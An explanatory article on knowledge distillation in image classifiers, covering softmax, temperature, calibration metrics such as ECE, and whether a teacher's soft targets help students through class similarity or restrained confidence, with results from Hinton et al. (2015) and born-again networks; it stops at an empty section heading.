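# Knowledge distillation as a regulariser: class similarity and calibrated confidence in image classifiers

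## What distillation, overconfidence and calibration are

Knowledge distillation is a method of training one neural network, the student, on the outputs of another, already trained network, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to obtain a small network that needs little computation and is nearly as accurate as a large one. The small network is often more accurate when trained on the teacher's outputs, with or without the correct answers, than when trained on the correct answers alone. The reason is not obvious, because the teacher usually learned from the same images and correct answers that are available to the student.

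Researchers have offered two explanations for why distillation helps the student: the teacher's outputs show which classes resemble each other, and they keep the student from becoming overconfident. The second explanation assumes that ordinary training makes image classifiers overconfident. This was clearly true in 2017, but the claim now needs qualification.

### From an image to a loss

An image classifier takes in an image and returns one number for each class it can recognise. These raw scores are the logits. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

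p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the logit of class k, and the sum runs over all classes. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1. The class with the highest probability is the network's prediction, and that probability is its confidence. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

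Training compares these probabilities with a target. The ordinary target is a hard label, which gives the correct class probability 1 and every other class 0. A soft target gives several classes some probability. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, illustrates the difference with the hard label [1, 0, 0] and the soft label [0.8, 0.1, 0.1]. The usual measure of the mismatch between target and output is the cross-entropy:

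loss = −Σ_k t_k log p_k

where t_k is the target's probability for class k. Under a hard label every term but one vanishes, and the loss is simply −log p_c, with c the correct class.

This loss keeps falling after the network has the answer right. If the first of the three classes is correct, logits of 2, 1 and 0 already give the right prediction, with a loss of 0.41. Doubling all three logits leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.87 and cuts the loss to 0.14. Tripling them raises the confidence to 0.95 and cuts the loss to 0.05, an eighth of its original value. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct class's logit is p_c − 1, which is negative for any finite set of logits, so each training step on that image pushes the logit further up.

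Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a network that classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower its loss by raising its confidence, and that a larger network has more capacity to do so. This does little harm on the training images, where nearly all the predictions are right. But on new images some predictions are wrong, and the logits are inflated for those too.

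Unlike a hard target, a soft target sets a point beyond which more confidence increases the loss, and much of the argument over distillation concerns this point. Against the target [0.8, 0.1, 0.1], the loss is lowest, at 0.64, when the output matches the target exactly. If the output moves on to [0.98, 0.01, 0.01], the loss rises to 0.94.

The temperature T is a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 at T = 2 give the same probabilities as logits of 2, 1 and 0 at T = 1. A temperature above 1 spreads probability more evenly across the classes, and a very high one makes the probabilities nearly equal. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the classes, so the predicted class stays the same.

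### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes at 80% confidence are right. An overconfident classifier is right less often than its confidence implies, and an underconfident one more often. Because a single prediction is either right or wrong, calibration has to be measured over many predictions. Researchers sort the predictions on a test set into groups of similar confidence, called bins, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy.

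A reliability diagram plots the result, with confidence along the horizontal axis and accuracy up the vertical one. Perfect calibration puts every bin on the diagonal, while overconfidence puts the bins below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may concern only a handful of images. The expected calibration error (ECE) takes the numbers into account:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

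where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n the total.

For example, a classifier's 100 predictions might fall into two confidence bins. The upper bin has 60 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.95, and 48 are right, so its accuracy is 0.80 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. The lower bin has 40 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.60, and 22 are right, so its accuracy is 0.55 and the gap is 0.05. The average gap, weighted by bin size, is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11%.

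The ECE formula uses absolute differences, so an ECE alone cannot show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. If 26 of the 40 predictions in the lower bin had been right instead of 22, that bin would be underconfident by 0.05 and the ECE would still be 0.11. Finding the direction of the error requires a reliability diagram or a comparison of average confidence with accuracy.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that the more accurate models in one family of networks had either higher or lower ECE than the others, depending on the number of bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions, so small differences between ECE figures from separate papers mean little.

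### How overconfident image classifiers are

Three datasets recur in this research. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images, at the same size, in 100 classes, which its makers grouped into 20 super-classes of five. The trees super-class, for example, contains maple, oak, palm, pine and willow. The standard version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

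Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, an older network with five layers, with a newer 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. A ResNet is a convolutional network (one that passes small filters across the image) with shortcut connections between its layers. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy, with an ECE of 16.53%. They then tested depth and width separately, adding layers with the number of filters fixed and adding filters with the depth fixed at 14 layers. Increasing either could reduce the classification error but substantially raised the ECE, though they were careful not to call size the cause.

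In their training curves for one ResNet on CIFAR-100, test error fell from 29% to 27% late in training, while cross-entropy on the same test images rose. The network was overfitting in its probabilities but not in its choice of class.

They recommended temperature scaling to fix this. It leaves the trained network unchanged, finds the single value of T that minimises the cross-entropy on held-out images, and divides all later logits by it. This doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. On the 110-layer ResNet, it cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. When a variant used a separate factor for each class, the factors came out nearly equal, which suggests that the problem was mostly the overall scale of the logits.

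Four years later, Minderer and colleagues measured 180 models from 16 families and found that some of the most accurate were now also among the best calibrated. These were above all the Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches using an architecture first designed for language, and MLP-Mixer, which also does without convolutions. One ViT misclassified 19.4% of ImageNet test images and had an ECE of 1.0%; a larger one misclassified 11.8% and had an ECE of 1.7%. Larger models within a family were still slightly less well calibrated, but the earlier trend towards worse calibration had ended. The amount of pretraining data did not explain the differences between families. When the data for one ResNet grew from 1.3 million to 300 million images, its ECE after temperature scaling stayed between 1.82% and 1.85%. Most of the models were still slightly overconfident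 on ordinary test images. The clear exception was EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, which was underconfident and was also the only family trained with label smoothing, a kind of soft target defined below.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) later reported underconfidence in other models. It compared three older architectures with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, all pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. On ImageNet test images, the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated. They were right more often than their confidence implied, whereas the networks of 2017 were overconfident. Hekler and colleagues listed architecture, pretraining, data augmentation and regularisation as possible causes, but did not try to separate their effects. Scaling with a single temperature again removed most of the calibration error.

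| Network | Test set | ECE before | ECE after one temperature | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-100 | 4.85% | 2.02% | Guo and colleagues |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% | Guo and colleagues |
| ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet | 5.48% | 1.86% | Guo and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 3.8% | 2.1% | Hekler and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet | 9.4% | 1.6% | Hekler and colleagues |

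A single temperature is not always enough. In *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps* (2026), temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 12.80% to 3.97%, while a more flexible curve reduced it to 1.78%.

Overconfidence still occurs in image classifiers. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured an ECE of 9.19% for a 50-layer ResNet after ordinary training with hard labels on CIFAR-100. A pretrained ViT that they fine-tuned on the same dataset reached 87.6% accuracy with an ECE of 9.56%. They also tracked the ResNet's calibration during training on CIFAR-10. Its ECE was lowest around epoch 60 of 200 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), then rose while accuracy improved only slightly. One would expect this if the later epochs mostly enlarged logits that were already in the right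 order.

Pretraining may improve calibration, but the evidence is mixed. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, several of them medical, and found that classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Yet in one comparison in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026), a ViT had an average confidence of 92.5% and an accuracy of 84.1%. The same network's accuracy dropped to 50.1%, and its confidence only to 83.9%, on kinds of object that belonged to a known class but were missing from the training images.

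For general-purpose models that accept images, confidence here means a number the model writes in its answer, not a softmax probability. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most of the models it tested in June 2026 were overconfident, one by 29 percentage points, while the best of the July models were nearly calibrated.

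The results on modest networks matter most for distillation, since a typical student is a small convolutional network trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. It is still fair to assume that such a network will be overconfident if trained on hard labels, but the same assumption is not safe for a large pretrained teacher. An underconfident teacher will give the student softer targets than the teacher's accuracy warrants.

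### Soft targets and the two explanations

A regulariser is anything added to training that limits overfitting to the training data. Weight decay, which keeps a network's internal parameters small, is a standard example, and Guo and colleagues found that stronger weight decay went on improving calibration well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Changing the targets can have a regularising effect too. The simplest way to do so is label smoothing, which Szegedy and colleagues introduced in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2016). It mixes the hard label with equal probability for all classes:

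smoothed target = (1 − λ) × hard label + λ / C

where C is the number of classes and λ sets the amount of smoothing, typically between 0.01 and 0.1 according to Roschewitz and colleagues. With ten classes and λ = 0.1, the correct class gets 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. The target confidence, meaning the probability that the target gives to the correct class, is then the same for every image in the dataset.

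Distillation takes its soft targets from the teacher. The common form of the loss is a weighted sum:

loss = (1 − α) × H(y, p) + α × T² × H(q_T, p_T)

H is cross-entropy, with the target written first. The hard-label term compares the hard label y with the student's probabilities p at temperature 1. The teacher term compares the teacher's probabilities q_T with the student's probabilities p_T, both at temperature T. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms, and the factor T² compensates for the weaker gradients at higher temperatures.

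At T = 1, distillation closely resembles label smoothing. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the two loss terms combine into a single cross-entropy with the target (1 − α)y + αq, where q is the teacher's output. Label smoothing uses the same formula with equal probabilities for q. With a teacher, the incorrect classes no longer get equal shares, and the target confidence varies from image to image.

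The class-similarity explanation is that distillation helps because the teacher gives some wrong classes more probability than others. Suppose a teacher looks at a photograph of a maple and gives 0.80 to maple, 0.12 to oak, 0.05 to willow and almost nothing to lorry. A hard label treats oak and lorry as equally wrong. The soft target shows that this maple looks rather like an oak, which a small student may not learn from hard labels alone. If distillation helps by passing on this knowledge about the classes, a target without that pattern should lose most of the benefit.

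The confidence explanation attributes the benefit of distillation to the target's probability of 0.80 for the correct class. Training on that target does not push the student's logits up without limit, and this would still be true if the remaining 0.20 were spread evenly over the other 99 classes of CIFAR-100. On this account, distillation is a regulariser, and a target with the same confidence but no class similarity should do nearly as well. Some versions of the argument emphasise easy examples, the images that the teacher classifies correctly with high confidence, because the student soon gets these right and a hard label then keeps pushing its confidence towards 1.

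Varying the temperature, the most obvious control, does not separate the effect of class similarity from that of lower target confidence. Raising the temperature lowers the target confidence and also makes the differences among the incorrect classes large enough to influence the student, so either effect could explain an improvement. Experiments that hold target confidence fixed while removing class similarity, or the reverse, are more informative.

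Two findings by Xie and colleagues complicate the confidence-based explanation. They grouped CIFAR-10 images by the network's confidence early in training, then tracked how that confidence changed under hard labels. Images with high early confidence kept it, while confidence on the uncertain images rose sharply and ended close to that of the easy ones. If hard labels do the most harm on difficult images, the emphasis on easy examples looks misplaced, though Xie and colleagues measured where confidence grows, not which soft targets improve a student's accuracy.

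Xie and colleagues also included distillation from two teachers in their comparison. With a 101-layer ResNet as the student, it lowered the ECE on CIFAR-100 from 8.97% to 7.17% and barely changed accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy rose slightly but the ECE also rose, from 5.95% to 7.36%, so a teacher's soft targets do not guarantee a better calibrated student.

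## Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015: soft targets on digits and speech

Both explanations begin with the paper that named distillation. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to replace an ensemble (several networks that predict by averaging their outputs) with one network that needed little enough computation to serve many users. Rich Caruana and colleagues had already shown in 2006 that a single small network could learn what a large ensemble had learned. The 2015 paper added the temperature and explained why a teacher's outputs make good targets. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*, a conference rejected the paper, and Hinton and colleagues presented it at a workshop. By 2025 it had more than 25,000 citations.

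### The information in small probabilities

The probabilities a teacher gives to the incorrect classes may all be tiny, but some are far larger than others. In the paper's example, a network will hardly ever take a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely still to take the car for a carrot. Hinton and colleagues argued that these ratios show how the teacher generalises to images it has not seen. A student trained to reproduce the ratios should generalise in a similar way.

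The ratios also differ between images of the same class. A teacher may give one handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. The soft targets therefore contain information about individual images (this 2 looks like a 3) as well as about classes.

At T = 1, however, numbers this small hardly affect training. If the student gives the 3 a probability of 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁶, its cross-entropy rises by only about 0.0001. Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, had avoided this problem by training the student on the teacher's logits and minimising the squared difference. In their example, probabilities of about 0.9999, 0.00004 and 0.000000002 correspond to logits of 30, 20 and 10, so the student has to match the two smaller values as well.

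Hinton and colleagues kept the probabilities and raised the temperature, for teacher and student alike. Suppose the teacher's logits for the car picture are 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot, and that there are no other classes:

| Temperature | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot | Truck divided by carrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.00005 | 55 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 2.7 |
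| 20 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 1.2 |

Raising T from 1 to 4 multiplies the truck's probability by about 70, enough to affect the student's loss noticeably. It also reduces the ratio of the truck's probability to the carrot's from 55 to 2.7, because the ratio between two classes is the exponential of their logit difference divided by T. A higher temperature therefore gives the incorrect classes more weight in the loss and makes their probabilities more similar. In principle the student loses nothing by this, because its own logits are divided by the same T. If it reproduces the ratio of 2.7 at T = 4, it will have the ratio of 55 when T returns to 1 after training.

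### The gradient of the teacher term

The gradient shows what the soft target does to each of the student's logits. Let z_i be the student's logit for class i and v_i the teacher's, and let p_i and q_i be the student's and the teacher's probabilities at temperature T. (Hinton and colleagues use p and q the other way round.) The teacher term for one image is

C = −Σ_j q_j log p_j, with log p_j = z_j / T − log Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

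A small increase in z_i changes log p_i at the rate (1 − p_i) / T and every other log p_j at the rate −p_i / T. Weighting these rates by the teacher's probabilities, which add up to 1, gives

∂C/∂z_i = −(1/T) × (q_i − p_i) = (p_i − q_i) / T

Training moves each of the student's logits against its gradient, so the logit for a class rises when the student gives that class less probability than the teacher does, and falls when the student gives it more.

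The gradient gets weaker as T rises, for two reasons. One is the division by T in the formula. The other is that a high temperature brings all the probabilities close together, so the difference p_i − q_i also shrinks. When T is large compared with the logits, exp(x) is close to 1 + x, and the student's probabilities become

p_i ≈ (1 + z_i / T) / (N + Σ_j z_j / T)

where N is the number of classes. If each network's logits sum to zero for every image, the denominator is simply N. The same approximation holds for the teacher, and the gradient becomes

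∂C/∂z_i ≈ (z_i − v_i) / (N T²)

The hard-label term always uses T = 1, so its gradient does not shrink this way. At T = 20 the teacher term would be about 400 times weaker and would have little effect compared with the hard-label term. Multiplying the teacher term by T² keeps the balance between the two terms roughly constant as the temperature changes.

With that factor included, the high-temperature gradient is (z_i − v_i) / N. Apart from the constant factor 1/N, this is the gradient of ½(z_i − v_i)², half the squared error between the logits. Ba and Caruana's method is thus the limiting case of distillation at high temperature.

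Two papers disagree over the assumption that the logits sum to zero. Chen, Wang and Chen (2021), in *Exploring the connection between knowledge distillation and logits matching*, noted that the gradients p_i − q_i always sum to zero across the classes, and concluded that the average of a network's logits stays where it started, near zero. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, measured the logits on CIFAR-100. The teacher's logits summed to nearly zero, but the student's sum moved far from zero as the temperature rose. The measurement is more reliable than the gradient argument because training adjusts a network's parameters and not its logits directly, so the average logit can still drift as the earlier layers change.

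The drift makes little difference to the main result. Without the assumption, the high-temperature loss equals half the variance, across classes, of the differences z_i − v_i. The student must still match the teacher's logits up to a shared additive constant, which the softmax ignores. With a 16-layer student and no hard-label term, Kim and colleagues measured CIFAR-100 accuracies of 72.90% at T = 1, 74.88% at T = 5 and 75.51% in the high-temperature limit. Matching the logits directly gave 75.54%, and hard labels alone gave 72.68%. For this student, nearly all of the benefit of distillation appeared only above T = 1.

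### How a soft target limits confidence on an easy example

The same gradient explains how distillation can restrain a student's confidence, although Hinton and colleagues did not work this out in their paper. Suppose that, at T = 1, the teacher gives the correct class of an easy example a probability of 0.95 and the student gives it 0.97. For that class's logit, the gradient of the teacher term is 0.97 − 0.95 = +0.02, which pushes the logit down. The gradient of the hard-label term is 0.97 − 1 = −0.03, which pushes it up. With equal weights, the upward push is slightly stronger, so the student's confidence keeps rising, but only to 0.975, where the gradients are +0.025 and −0.025 and cancel.

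With weight α on the teacher term, the student's confidence settles at 1 − α(1 − q), where q is the teacher's confidence. For α = 0.9 this gives 0.955 in the example. With hard labels alone, α is 0 and the formula gives 1, which no finite logits can reach. Hinton and colleagues usually got their best results with a much lower weight on the hard labels than on the soft targets. In this calculation, that weighting puts the student's confidence close to the teacher's.

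The student's final confidence can be much higher than the confidence in a softened target. In the car example, the target confidence at T = 4 is 0.77, but a student that matches this target exactly has the same logit differences as the teacher, so its confidence is 0.9975 once the temperature is back at 1. The teacher's confidence at T = 1 is therefore the limit for a student that only matches soft targets. A hard label can pull the student past that limit, and raising the temperature changes how far. If there are only two classes, the teacher's confidence is again 0.95 and the weights are equal, the student settles at about 0.958 at T = 4, with the factor T² included, compared with 0.975 at T = 1.

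An overconfident teacher therefore restrains its student very little. If the teacher's confidence on an easy image is 0.9999, the student's confidence can rise at least that high before training pushes it back down. If the teacher is even more confident, its target stays almost hard after softening. For example, if the BMW logit were 30 instead of 10, the target confidence at T = 4 would still be 0.998. *Consistently Informative Soft-Label Temperature for Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes how one fixed temperature gives some images much harder targets than others. One of its experiments raised the temperature from 4 to 5 for only the images with these harder targets.

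### Handwritten digits

Hinton and colleagues first tested distillation on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Their teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units each. They regularised it strongly with limits on its weights and with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. They also shifted the training images by up to two pixels in any direction. The teacher made 67 errors on the test set, while a smaller network with two layers of 800 units and no regularisation made 146. When they also trained this smaller network to match the teacher's outputs at T = 20, it made 74 errors. *Dark knowledge*, a set of slides by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean on the same work, confirms that the student was still trained on the hard labels, without dropout or shifted images.

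Distillation thus closed about nine tenths of the gap between student and teacher, but the comparison does not isolate the soft targets' effect on overfitting, because the teacher had also learned from shifted digits that the student never saw. Hinton and colleagues counted what the teacher learned from those digits as part of what the soft targets passed on.

*Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017), which Hinton co-wrote, gives a rough idea of what limiting confidence can do without a teacher. It added a penalty on confident outputs to the loss. The penalty contains no information about which digits resemble each other. On MNIST, without shifted images, a network trained with this penalty had a test error of 1.17%, or about 117 errors in 10,000, compared with 1.28% for a network trained with dropout instead. The distilled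 network made 74 errors. The networks were not the same, and knowledge of shifted digits may account for much of the difference, but the figures make it hard to attribute the distilled network's MNIST result to restrained confidence alone.

In one experiment in the 2015 paper, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student then made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on its 1,010 threes. Most of these errors occurred because the student's bias for the 3, a constant it adds to that class's logit for every image, was much too low. When the researchers raised this bias by 3.5, the errors fell to 109, only 14 of them on threes. The student recognised 98.6% of the threes without having seen one in training. They chose 3.5 for its results on the test set, so the figure is somewhat optimistic, but adjusting one constant cannot give a network information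 about the shape of a digit. In a more extreme version, the student trained only on sevens and eights. It got 47.3% of the test images wrong, and 13.2% after a similar correction.

Only the pattern of probabilities over the incorrect classes can explain this. If every soft target had split its remaining probability evenly among those classes, the 3 would have received the same small share on every image, and the student could not have learned what distinguishes a 3 from the other digits. The experiment shows that class similarity can carry a great deal of information from teacher to student. It does not show how much a student needs that information in ordinary distillation, where the student also sees labelled 3s.

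The best temperature depended on the student's size. For students with at least 300 units in each hidden layer, all temperatures above 8 gave similar results. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked clearly better than higher or lower ones. Hinton and colleagues explained that in the high-temperature limit every logit counts equally, including the strongly negative logits of digits that look nothing like the image. The teacher's training barely constrains these logits, so they may be mostly noise. A moderate temperature lets a very small student, which has no capacity to spare, ignore them.

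Later work has not settled on one best temperature. Frank and Davis (2026), in *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation*, tested nine values from 1 to 40 on images. With long training and teachers pretrained on ImageNet, temperatures of 10 and above worked surprisingly well. One student on CIFAR-100 reached 84.2% at T = 1 and 85.0% at T = 20. For teachers trained from scratch, T = 1 was often best. Frank and Davis suspect that these teachers had not learned much about how the classes are related. For language models, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports the best results at T = 1 and worse ones above T = 3, particularly for small students, and attributes the decline to shrinking ratios between the probabilities of incorrect answers.

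### Speech recognition with 3% of the data

The main evidence that soft targets act as a regulariser comes from a speech experiment. The network was a slightly outdated version of the one used for voice search on Android phones. It had eight hidden layers and 85 million parameters, and it assigned each frame, a short step of a recording, to one of 14,000 classes of speech sound. The full training set contained about 2,000 hours of spoken English, or about 700 million frames.

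Hinton and colleagues trained the same architecture on 3% of these frames, about 20 million, once with hard labels and once with soft targets from the network trained on the full set. According to their slides, the soft-target student also used the hard labels.

| Training data | Targets | Frame accuracy in training | Frame accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Hard labels | 63.4% | 58.9% |
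| 3% | Hard labels | 67.3% | 44.5% |
| 3% | Soft targets and hard labels | 65.4% | 57.0% |

With hard labels the network overfitted badly, with a gap of almost 23 percentage points between training and test accuracy. Test accuracy peaked at 44.5% and then dropped sharply, so Hinton, Vinyals and Dean had to stop the training early. With soft targets the gap was about 8 points, and the student's test accuracy settled at 57.0% without early stopping, less than two points below the network trained on all the data.

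The soft targets clearly acted as a regulariser. The slides describe them as a very good one because they "prevent the model from being too sure" and because each training case constrains the weights more. A hard label chosen from 14,000 classes can supply at most about 14 bits of information, whereas a soft target supplies a probability for every class. Pereyra and colleagues also combined both explanations two years later, when they wrote that distillation regularises a network through the ratios between the probabilities of incorrect classes.

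### Added information or regularisation

The speech experiment cannot show which of these reasons matters more. The teacher had learned from all 700 million frames, so its outputs on the 20 million that the student saw also reflect what it had learned from the rest. Part of the student's gain may come from this extra information, and part from targets that are harder to overfit. Separating the two would have taken at least one more run, either with a teacher trained on the same 20 million frames or with label smoothing and no teacher, and Hinton and colleagues reported neither. They described soft targets as a way of communicating regularities from a model trained on all of the data, which is closer to a transfer of information than to regularisation in the usual sense.

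Later experiments confirm that soft targets can carry such information. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) gave random labels from three classes to points on a plane and trained a teacher until it had memorised all of them. A student trained on 60% of the points reached about 30% accuracy on the other 40% with hard labels, roughly chance, and about 50% with the teacher's soft targets. Because the labels were random, there was no rule to learn, and no regulariser could have raised the student's accuracy above chance. The student must have learned something about the missing labels from the teacher's outputs on other points.

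In *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, Zhao and Zhu (2023) compared how fast a student approaches its teacher with hard labels and with soft targets. They proved that, for a teacher with S possible inputs and A classes and a student that sees n examples, the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to √(SA/n) with hard labels drawn from the teacher's distribution, and to S/n with complete soft targets. Halving the distance therefore takes four times as many examples with hard labels and twice as many with soft targets, where the number of classes no longer matters. The theorem covers only how fast the student approaches the teacher. It treats the teacher's probabilities as the truth, so it does not explain why a student might classify new images better than if it had learned from hard labels.

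The 2015 work contains two better tests of regularisation, in which the teacher had no additional data. Hinton and colleagues trained ten copies of the full speech network on the full training set, differing only in their random starting values. Together they reached a frame accuracy of 61.1%. A single student of the same size, trained on their averaged outputs and the hard labels, reached 60.8%, against 58.9% for the network trained on hard labels alone. The share of words the system got wrong fell only from 10.9% to 10.7%. The slides also include an experiment on MNIST with no finished teacher. Ten small networks trained separately made about 158 errors each, and 143 when they voted as an ensemble. When each network was also trained to match the group's average output, it made about 126 errors on its own.

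A teacher can also improve a student that already classifies speech frames more accurately than it does. In *Recurrent Neural Network Training with Dark Knowledge Transfer*, Tang, Wang and Zhang (2015) used a simple network to teach a more complex recurrent one, on the same 7,137 recorded utterances. The teacher classified 45.2% of held-out frames correctly, and the student reached 51.9% with hard labels alone. Adding the teacher's outputs at T = 1 raised the student's accuracy to 53.7%. Tang and colleagues explicitly treated the teacher term as a regulariser. They argued that it steadies training because the gradient p − q vanishes on every example once the student matches the teacher, whereas a hard label always leaves some error. However, the teacher had a lower word error rate than the student without distillation, 11.40% against 13.57%, so its outputs may still have contained information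 the student lacked.

In all these experiments, the soft targets both lowered the target confidence and supplied class similarity. Researchers who recently tried to remove the similarity got different results. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) replaced the teacher's output with equal probabilities for all classes, which at T = 1 amounts to label smoothing. Across more than 4,000 trained networks, this control often improved accuracy the most, and they concluded that distillation regularises more than it transfers knowledge. Frank and Davis ran a similar control at higher temperatures, replacing each soft target with a smoothed label of equal entropy, meaning one whose probability was equally spread out. Their students did worse without the teacher's pattern of probabilities, even where those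 of the incorrect classes differed by only about 0.0001.

The teachers may explain part of the disagreement. Frank and Davis worked mainly with pretrained teachers and found that the benefit shrank when they fine-tuned a teacher for longer, because its outputs came to resemble smoothed labels. Temperature is a less convincing explanation. Mason-Williams and colleagues ran their main experiments at T = 1, where small probabilities have little effect, but when they raised the temperature, their students resembled the teachers less.

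Hinton and colleagues did not test the other half of the claim, that soft targets keep a student from being overconfident. They reported error counts, frame accuracies and word error rates, but did not compare the teacher's or the student's confidence with its accuracy. Their results therefore don't show whether the student trained on 3% of the speech data, which reached 57.0% frame accuracy, was well calibrated or had copied overconfidence from its teacher, whose average confidence may have been well above its 58.9% accuracy.

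## Born-again networks, 2018: students taught by a copy of themselves

The teachers in the 2015 experiments usually had more data or capacity than their students, or averaged the predictions of an ensemble. Self-distillation removes most of these advantages because the teacher and student have the same architecture. If both networks also train on the same images and the student still beats its teacher, something other than a stronger teacher must explain the gain.

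Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) ran this test in *Born-Again Neural Networks*. They trained a network on hard labels until it converged. Then they started a new network of the same design from different random weights and trained it, on the same schedule, to match the first network's outputs. Each student then taught the next. They left the temperature at 1, and in the main runs the students trained without the hard labels.

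Most of their networks were DenseNets, convolutional networks in which each layer also receives the outputs of the earlier layers in its block. These are the test errors on CIFAR-100, in per cent:

| Parameters | Teacher | First student | Second student | Third student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 million | 18.25 | 17.61 | 17.22 | 16.59 |
| 16.1 million | 17.69 | 16.62 | 16.44 | 16.72 |
| 22.4 million | 17.16 | 16.26 | 16.30 | 15.50 |
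| 50.4 million | 16.87 | 16.13 | 16.13 | not trained |

All four first-generation students beat their teachers, by 0.64 to 1.07 percentage points, or roughly 60 to 110 of the 10,000 test images. Later generations were less consistent. Of the three third-generation students, two were clearly better than their first-generation counterparts and one was slightly worse.

Furlanello and colleagues also trained a second set of first-generation students, changing only the random seed. The two sets' errors differed by at most 0.13 percentage points for the three larger networks, but for the smallest the error was 17.61% with the first seed and 16.95% with the second. The seed alone can therefore change the error by two thirds of a point, as much as some of the gains in the table.

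On CIFAR-10, five of eight students beat their teachers and three did slightly worse. Errors were already below 7%, so there was less to gain, and with ten classes there was also less class similarity to learn.

The student and its teacher start from different random weights and make different mistakes, so the student is not really a copy. When Furlanello and colleagues averaged the outputs of the three smallest students, the error fell to 15.68%, almost a percentage point below the best of the three. A teacher's outputs may therefore contain information that its student would have missed, even with the same capacity and data. A teacher can help even if it is less accurate than the student. The 16.1-million-parameter DenseNet had an error of 17.69% after training on hard labels, and 16.79% after learning from a Wide-ResNet (a ResNet with more filters per layer) whose own error was 19.08%.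 But the DenseNet's error was 24.93% when its teacher was a Wide-ResNet with an error of 30.05%. Li Yuan and colleagues studied weak teachers in 2020.

### Weighting the images

Furlanello and colleagues removed parts of the teacher's output to find out which ones mattered. Their first control was based on the gradient for the correct class's logit. If the student gives that class probability p, the gradient is p − 1 with a hard label and p − q with a teacher that gives it probability q. A lower q reduces the image's effect on the student. The researchers compared this to training on hard labels with a weight on each image, where the weight is lower when the teacher is less confident.

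The control did exactly that. It discarded everything in the teacher's output except the highest probability, and used this number to weight the image's ordinary hard-label loss:

weight of image s = m_s / Σ_u m_u

Here m_s is the teacher's highest probability for image s, and the sum runs over the images in the same training batch. In a batch of two images with highest probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.5 each.

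The comparison between p − q and a weighted p − 1 holds only early in training. Suppose the teacher gives the correct class 0.95. When the student gives it 0.10, the distillation gradient is −0.85 and the weighted hard-label gradient is 0.95 × (−0.90), or about −0.86. Once the student reaches 0.97, distillation pushes the logit down, while the weighted hard label still pushes it up. Weighting reduces an image's influence on training but doesn't limit the student's confidence. Jiaxi Tang and colleagues corrected the weighting idea in 2020.

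### Shuffling the incorrect classes

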